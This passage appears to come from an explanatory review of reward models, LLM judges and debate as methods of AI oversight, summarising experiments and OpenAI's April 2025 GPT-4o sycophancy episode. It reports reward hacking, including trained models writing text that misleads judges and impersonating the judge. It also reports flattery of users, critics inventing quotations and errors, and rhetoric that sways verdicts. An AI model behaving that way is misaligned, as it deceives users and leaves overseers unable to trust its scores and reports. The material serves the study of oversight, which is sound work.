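| Longer | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Longer, with markdown | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

This model would score 100% on the easy and normal tests. On the hard test, which consists of the three cells above the diagonal, it would score 67% because it rates the most elaborate wrong answer above the plain correct one. *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024, and even the best struggled to do better than guessing when style favored the wrong answer. Many of them would have scored much higher on a test where style didn't favor the wrong answer.

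*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested whether reward models could predict which of two texts people preferred, using 1,800 pairs in two languages that didn't differ in grammatical errors, factual mistakes or length. Standard reward models were right 52.7% of the time, about the same as guessing, so they may depend heavily on those differences in ordinary use. Relying on differences in factual accuracy is not a fault, however, because accuracy is part of a text's substance. Reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring were right 81.8% of the time, but general reasoning models used as judges, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than ordinary language models.

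Neither benchmark varies stance and the quality of the reasons independently. The congestion-charge versions suggest a way to test a reward model on this. An experimenter would write a sound and a flawed argument for each side, then check whether the reward model ever scored a flawed argument for one side above a sound argument for the other.

### How training can exploit a small preference

Suppose a reward model's score is 0.9 times an answer's quality plus 0.3 times its tone. If quality and tone vary independently and by equal amounts in ordinary answers, the score's correlation with quality is 0.95, and a developer who tested the reward model on those answers would think it excellent. If two answers differ by one point in quality, the worse one scores higher only if its tone is more than three points better.

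The developer now uses the score to train a language model. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes it more likely to write answers like those that scored highest. If many of its answers already vary in tone but few contain better reasoning, training has far more chances to reinforce tone. In this example, tone is ten times cheaper to improve, so one unit of effort improves it by a point, while a point of quality takes ten units. With ten units to spend, the developer could get any of these results:

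| Effort spent on | Change in quality | Change in tone | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | +1.0 | 0 | +0.90 |
| Half on each | +0.5 | +5 | +1.95 |
| Tone only | 0 | +10 | +3.00 |

Training reinforces the changes that raise the score most, so it improves only the tone. The score rises by three points, but the answers are no better. The earlier correlation of 0.95 doesn't prevent this, because it comes from answers written before any model had been trained to raise the score.

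In practice, tone can improve only so much. If it could rise by only two points, two units would go to tone and the other eight to quality, which would improve by 0.8 points. A preference for tone therefore does the most damage when models can keep raising their scores through tone, or when doing so makes the content worse.

Training can similarly amplify a preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's choices. If raters favor answers that support a user's position, the learned reward favors agreement. When the user is mistaken, weak training increases agreement if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones, and reduces it if they earn less.

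Strong training can turn a modest preference among raters into a much stronger tendency in the language model. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters choose an answer that agrees with a mistaken user over one that corrects the user. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answer then scores 0.41 points higher. If the language model originally agreed in half of such cases, the formula that Christian and colleagues use gives a rate of 60% after training with β = 1, and 88% with the stronger training of β = 5.

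### Higher judge scores without more knowledge

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that score higher with an LLM judge also do better on questions with known answers. They compared versions of Llama 3 8B before and after preference training with DPO. An early version of GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on Arena-Hard, and 19 other benchmarks measured knowledge, instruction following and safety.

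| First-stage training data | Judge's score, before and after DPO | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

*The last three columns show the change in points after DPO.*

The judge's score rose every time, and more than doubled for two of the models, while scores on knowledge benchmarks fell slightly. The changes in instruction following were too small to distinguish from chance. These results match what we would expect from the illustration if preference training mainly improves style. But a reply can become clearer or more useful without the model learning new facts, and those benchmarks wouldn't measure that improvement.

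The researchers therefore edited the highest-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The score fell by 96% when they rewrote the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone, by 63% when they compressed them, by 13% when they changed one important fact in each, and by 8% when they made the wording bland and repetitive. The sarcastic edit affected the whole answer and the factual edit only one point, so the two drops aren't directly comparable. Still, most users would rather have a rude correct answer than a polite one with an important fact reversed.

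Four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave an overall score and separate scores for five qualities. The correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness and 0.727 for safety. These correlations compare whole models, and a judge's overall assessment may have influenced its style score, so they don't show that style caused the overall score.

The evidence points to a weak correlation between judges' preferences and concrete measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following. The paper's abstract claims there is no correlation, which is too strong even by the paper's own figures. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard had correlations of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two sets of benchmarks with known answers. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate.

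### Training against judges that reason

Judges that reason are often more accurate, but a developer also needs to know what happens when a model trains against them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (March 2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge, scoring answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges and used gpt-oss-120b to score the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

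The models soon earned almost the maximum score from the judges they trained against. When those judges didn't reason, the same models' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning that a model earns more reward without doing better at the task the reward is supposed to measure. Larger judges delayed the reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

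| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rose |

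*Agreement is Krippendorff's α multiplied by 100.*

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict the results of training models against that judge. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the models still exploited it. The 4B judge had slightly lower agreement than the 8B judge that learned without examples, yet only the 4B judge led to high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Training the judges on longer reasoning also led to higher scores.

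The high scores were undeserved. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained against the 4B judge and found that the model no longer tried to do what users asked, but wrote text that misled the judge about the task and how well the answer had done it. gpt-oss-120b also accepted these answers, so its scores rose because the deception had become more effective.

The method also worked on a judge not used in training. GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard, scored this 8B model at 89.6% for creative writing, above Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another version, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% for creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, even after an adjustment for style. The judge gpt-oss-120b still accepted the deception when its prompt was changed to warn specifically about it.

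This is more than a preference for a pleasant tone, since statistically correcting for length or formatting would not restore the missing answer. The two other language models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so a failure this severe may depend on the model. Both affected judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be less vulnerable. Even so, training a small model for a higher score was enough to expose a weakness in much stronger judges. Debate would carry the same risk if developers used it as a training method.

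### Public rankings and human voters

People have preferences about style too, and their choices can end up in training data. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. In August 2024, its researchers added an adjustment for style, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe. With length as the only style feature, the adjusted model is

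$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+\gamma z)}} \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}$$

Here s is a model's strength, ℓ is the length of its answer, and γ is the effect of length, which the researchers estimate from the votes. Suppose A's answer has 600 tokens and B's has 200, so z is 0.5. If γ is 1 and the two models are equally strong, A has a 62% chance of winning. The ranking then attributes A's extra wins to length instead of strength.

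The full adjustment also covers headings, bold type and lists, though length had by far the largest effect. After this adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) also adjusted Arena's ranking for emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. According to Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the model to make fun of them.

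These results describe human voters, and they don't prove that voters chose answers for their tone. Longer and more cheerful answers may have been better too, in which case adjusting for style would also remove some real quality. Li and colleagues propose randomized trials to settle this. LLM judges may not share the voters' taste. Those that Lukassen and colleagues tested often disfavored emotional explanations, but the explanations were about mathematics and science, and ordinary chat calls for a different tone.

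A reward model trained on the votes could learn to favor cheerful answers by predicting the voters accurately, so checking it against more votes would reveal no error. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses Arena votes to build a harder test from pairs in which style favors one answer but the human voter chose the other. A reward model that scores style alone will fail this test. But the test treats the voter's choice as correct, so it can't detect a fault that the reward model shares with the voters.

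### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and support their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

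OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the earlier illustration, the new signal would have lowered the weight on quality relative to the weight on pleasing the user.

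OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because of the users' response.

The ratings and the trial show that people sometimes rewarded a model for agreeing with them. They don't show that a reward model scored a good argument incorrectly, because a signal based on thumbs-up ratings may have measured users' approval correctly. The change in the model is clearer than its cause, because OpenAI altered several things at once, including how ChatGPT uses memories of past conversations. OpenAI's account of the cause is an early assessment, not a controlled experiment. Training otherwise identical models with and without the ratings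 would show how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The tests address sycophancy more directly, since a user can stay satisfied for a long time with a model that never points out a mistake.

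## Debate experiments and what they show about oversight

Training a model on users' approval does little to reward it for pointing out its own mistakes. In debate, a second model is rewarded for pointing them out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that a judge can't answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a person or a weaker model then picks the answer that seems correct. In training, the winner gets the reward.

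Suppose the question is whether buses ran faster after a city introduced its congestion charge, and the correct answer is yes. One debater cites journey times for the whole year. The other cites a single month to argue that buses slowed down. The first debater replies that roadworks had closed a bridge that month. The judge only has to check the dates of the roadworks, rather than analyze a year of records.

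Debate's central assumption is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so the debater with the true answer should usually win. But the judge also has to recognize a good refutation. A judge who prefers the more confident speaker, or who already has an opinion on the question, could still choose the wrong answer.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer and the judge can often ask it questions. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 50%.

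### Judges who can't see the evidence

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. They wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. A tool marked which quotations appeared in the story.

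| Help given to the judge | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The results supported the central assumption. Debaters won more often when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew as the researchers made them more persuasive, so the judges became more accurate. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate.

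The quotations seem to have helped LLM judges more than the arguments did. GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate when the debaters could show only quotations, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could argue but had no quotation tool. Debate was therefore partly a way to give the judge evidence it lacked, which is useful but different from helping a judge assess reasoning about evidence that everyone can see.

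Khan and colleagues also found four biases in their LLM judges. The judges favored longer arguments, favored an answer because of where it appeared, were overconfident, and sometimes believed quotations that the tool had not verified, although the prompt told them not to. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in a verdict that it reversed when the two answers swapped places. The human judges tended to be underconfident. The researchers limited argument length and judged each debate with the answers in both orders to reduce the length and position biases.

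### Judges with beliefs of their own

The judges in that experiment had no reason to care how the stories ended. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a topic on which people had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, acted as debater and consultant. The figures below show the judges' accuracy before and after 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

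| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and skeptics. The paper emphasizes debate's larger advantage over consultancy for mainstream judges, whose final accuracy was about 15 points higher with debate. For skeptics it was 4.7 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the advantage differs between the groups because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate.

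In the consultancy sessions, where no opponent challenged the consultant, correct consultants changed judges' minds more often than mistaken ones did. Judges who had been wrong switched to the correct answer 75% of the time when a correct consultant contradicted them, while judges who had been right switched to the wrong answer 51% of the time when a mistaken consultant contradicted them.

GPT-4o also judged debates in this study. With an ordinary prompt, its verdicts were correct in 69.8% of debates, about the same as the human judges. Its accuracy was 78.5% when the researchers gave it a human participant's background and beliefs and told the debaters about them.

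### People and newer models on unfamiliar topics

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people and models on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters and the consultant were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the condition with the largest effect, the accuracy of people who read a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

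The 16-point gain probably overestimates how much debate improves people's accuracy. The percentages match 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, which is a small sample. That group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Two other groups read a debate before discussing the question with others. After reading, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across the three groups was about 10 points.

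The LLM judges started with much higher accuracy, probably because their training data included the relevant facts. GPT-5.2 could improve by at most 15 points, while the people who started at 41.3% could improve by 59. The last column below therefore shows the change in the number of wrong answers, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in wrong answers |
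|---|---|---|---|
| People, condition with the largest effect | 41.3% | 57.6% | −28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | −43%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +6%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | +11%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | +43%* |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | +90% |

*\*Change in accuracy not statistically significant.*

By this measure, GPT-5.2 corrected a larger share of its mistakes than the people did, so the paper's title is too strong. The effect of debate varied by model. It clearly harmed Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, and may have harmed Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

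To test judges that started out wrong, the researchers wrote a true or false general belief about the topic into the prompt. When the belief was false, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers instructed the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some of the difference between the two models may reflect how each handled the conflict between those instructions.

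### When the better-rated argument loses

A judge's own view may also decide debates that have no correct answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used 145 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They first measured which side each of four models favored by asking repeatedly in different words. The models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, then debated each other with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

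All four debater models won more often when they argued for the side they favored. GPT-5-chat then compared each model's arguments for the two sides, without being told which side the model favored. It usually rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant, even though the models won less often with them.

The researchers take the debaters' success when arguing for their own views as support for the assumption that lying is harder, but belief-driven scoring could also explain it. When both debaters argued at the same time, Haiku chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, even though different models argued for it. If the debaters and Haiku mostly favored the same sides, a debater arguing for its own view would usually be arguing for Haiku's view too. Comparing results on questions where Haiku disagreed with the debater would help separate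 the two explanations. Human ratings of the arguments would also help, since GPT-5-chat may have its own biases.

### Rhetoric and skilled advocates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether rhetoric could change people's verdicts on four detective puzzles with known culprits. In each debate, one LLM accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers reported the verdicts of 369 people, each of whom read one debate and was offered a bonus for choosing correctly.

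In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches using one of four kinds of rhetorical device, involving length, early framing, faulty logic or technical-sounding language. They did this equally often for the truthful side and the false one. To measure the effect, they fitted the model

$$P(\text{side A wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta X)}}$$

Here X is 1 if the researchers altered side A, −1 if they altered side B, and 0 if they altered neither. The number α describes how often A wins an unaltered debate, and β is the effect of the rhetoric. On average, the altered side's chance of winning rose by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the two sides were otherwise equally likely to win, side A would win about 59% of the time when its own speeches used a rhetorical device and 41% when its opponent's did.

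The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was significant on its own, because each was based on a fraction of the participants. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so that reason may account for part of their effect.

Liu and colleagues also tested the debates on six LLMs first, and kept an altered debate only if the change moved at least one model toward the altered side and none away from it. Rhetoric chosen without this filter might affect people less. But the filter didn't use human verdicts, so it can't have created the effect by selecting debates that happened to sway the participants.

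People chose the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The paper attributes this difference to speaking order, but each puzzle used only one order, so the two puzzles in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. Running every puzzle in both orders would test this. Overall accuracy was slightly above 50%, which suggests that these debates did not make the culprit easy to identify.

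Only about 30% of participants correctly identified the side altered with rhetoric, and they chose that side less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%). Spotting the rhetoric may have protected them, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. People whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is also only a correlation, but it would be worth testing whether instructing people to check the physical evidence helps.

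Current models are strong persuaders even without a debate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A consultant with that ability argues unopposed. In a debate, both sides have it, so the result depends on whether persuasiveness helps the truthful side more, as it did in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

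LLM judges also respond to an advocate's skill. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed. Four LLMs wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judge set-ups, using the same models or different ones, decided the cases. Assignment to sides was random, so an advocate should win half the time if its skill makes no difference. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges, the range was 66% to 79%.

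A stronger advocate may find better legal points, in which case a judge should favor it. To reduce that difference, the researchers repeated the test after giving every advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case. The stronger advocates' overall advantage changed little for most judges, which suggests that these advocates didn't win just by finding points the others had missed. Being less affected by the advocates doesn't necessarily make a judge better. The least affected judge, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, may have been unable to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

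### Panels of judges

A panel can outvote one judge's mistake, but only if the other judges don't make the same one. The table shows how often a majority vote would be right if each judge decided 70% of debates correctly.

| Judges' mistakes | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70.0% | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| All wrong on the same 20% of debates, independent on the rest | 70.0% | 76.6% | 79.5% |
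| Identical | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

In the second row, no panel of any size can do better than 80%. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they took a majority vote over several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo. Three votes raised its accuracy by 4 points, and further votes added nothing.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They gave some copies in each panel a true belief about the topic and the rest a false one, with one more copy on one side than the other. The true belief had the majority half the time, which kept accuracy near 50%. Majority voting after the debate was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

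Discussion among judges mostly spread the majority's view. When three judges had to agree, those in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and those in the majority 5%. The panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 26% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs 18% of the time.

Mixed panels did better, with discussion raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels drawn from five different models. The researchers also gave these judges different personal backgrounds, so the gain may have come from the backgrounds, the models or both. A developer who wants an LLM jury should at least use models that make different mistakes. Models from different companies may not, since many of them take the same side on contested issues.

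Human judges' verdicts improved with voting but not with discussion. Panels that weighted each person's vote by confidence went from 45.8% correct before the debate to 65.3% after it. Groups that discussed the debate were 63.0% correct before the discussion and 62.2% after it. More confident people were more often right. Those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all the judgments in that analysis.

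### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that could see all the work they had to assess, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, then decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike the debaters in most of the other experiments, neither copy had to defend an answer it would otherwise have rejected.

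The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which only the proposer spoke. They measured F1, averaged over the labels "correct" and "incorrect". They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in F1 from adding debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
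|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

*The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.*

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge often summarized the critic's view instead of checking it. Because the same two pairs lacked both a clear critic advantage and consistent checking, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both before using debate to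 produce rewards.

The gains came mainly from catching errors. In the three pairs that benefited, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than with consultancy, and rejected about as many correct ones. Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations made judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Debate addresses this problem because a critic gives the judge a specific reason to reject an answer.

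Further rounds added little, since judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time with or without the rebuttals. In these tasks, a single independent objection worked as well as a full debate and cost less.

A critic may not be enough if the system is far stronger than its overseer. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight methods across four games. For a given skill gap, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

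### Training with a critic

The critics in those experiments were not trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash both to solve difficult mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as the judge and stayed fixed during training. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

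Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed close to it. The researchers compared both results with training on the correct answers, which gives an approximate upper limit:

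$$\frac{\text{debate} - \text{judge alone}}{\text{correct answers} - \text{judge alone}} = \frac{74.75-72.63}{77.31-72.63} \approx 0.45$$

Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap, or only about two percentage points. Staying near peak accuracy matters more. A developer with no correct answers to check against couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall and training should stop.

The result depended on a word limit. In early experiments without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think players trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

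The critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but it earned points only when the judge rejected them, so even with the limit it learned to object to almost everything. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic often invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. In that setting, letting the other player reply to the critique made the judge more accurate. Rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because its untrained critics raised fewer false objections for the proposer to correct.

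Kenton and colleagues also used the correct answers to train critics separately. A critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or too noisy to learn from. A critic can therefore identify a wrong answer and still fail to persuade the judge. The researchers expect sound arguments to be harder to tell from merely persuasive ones on questions without a checkable answer, where they have not yet tried debate training.
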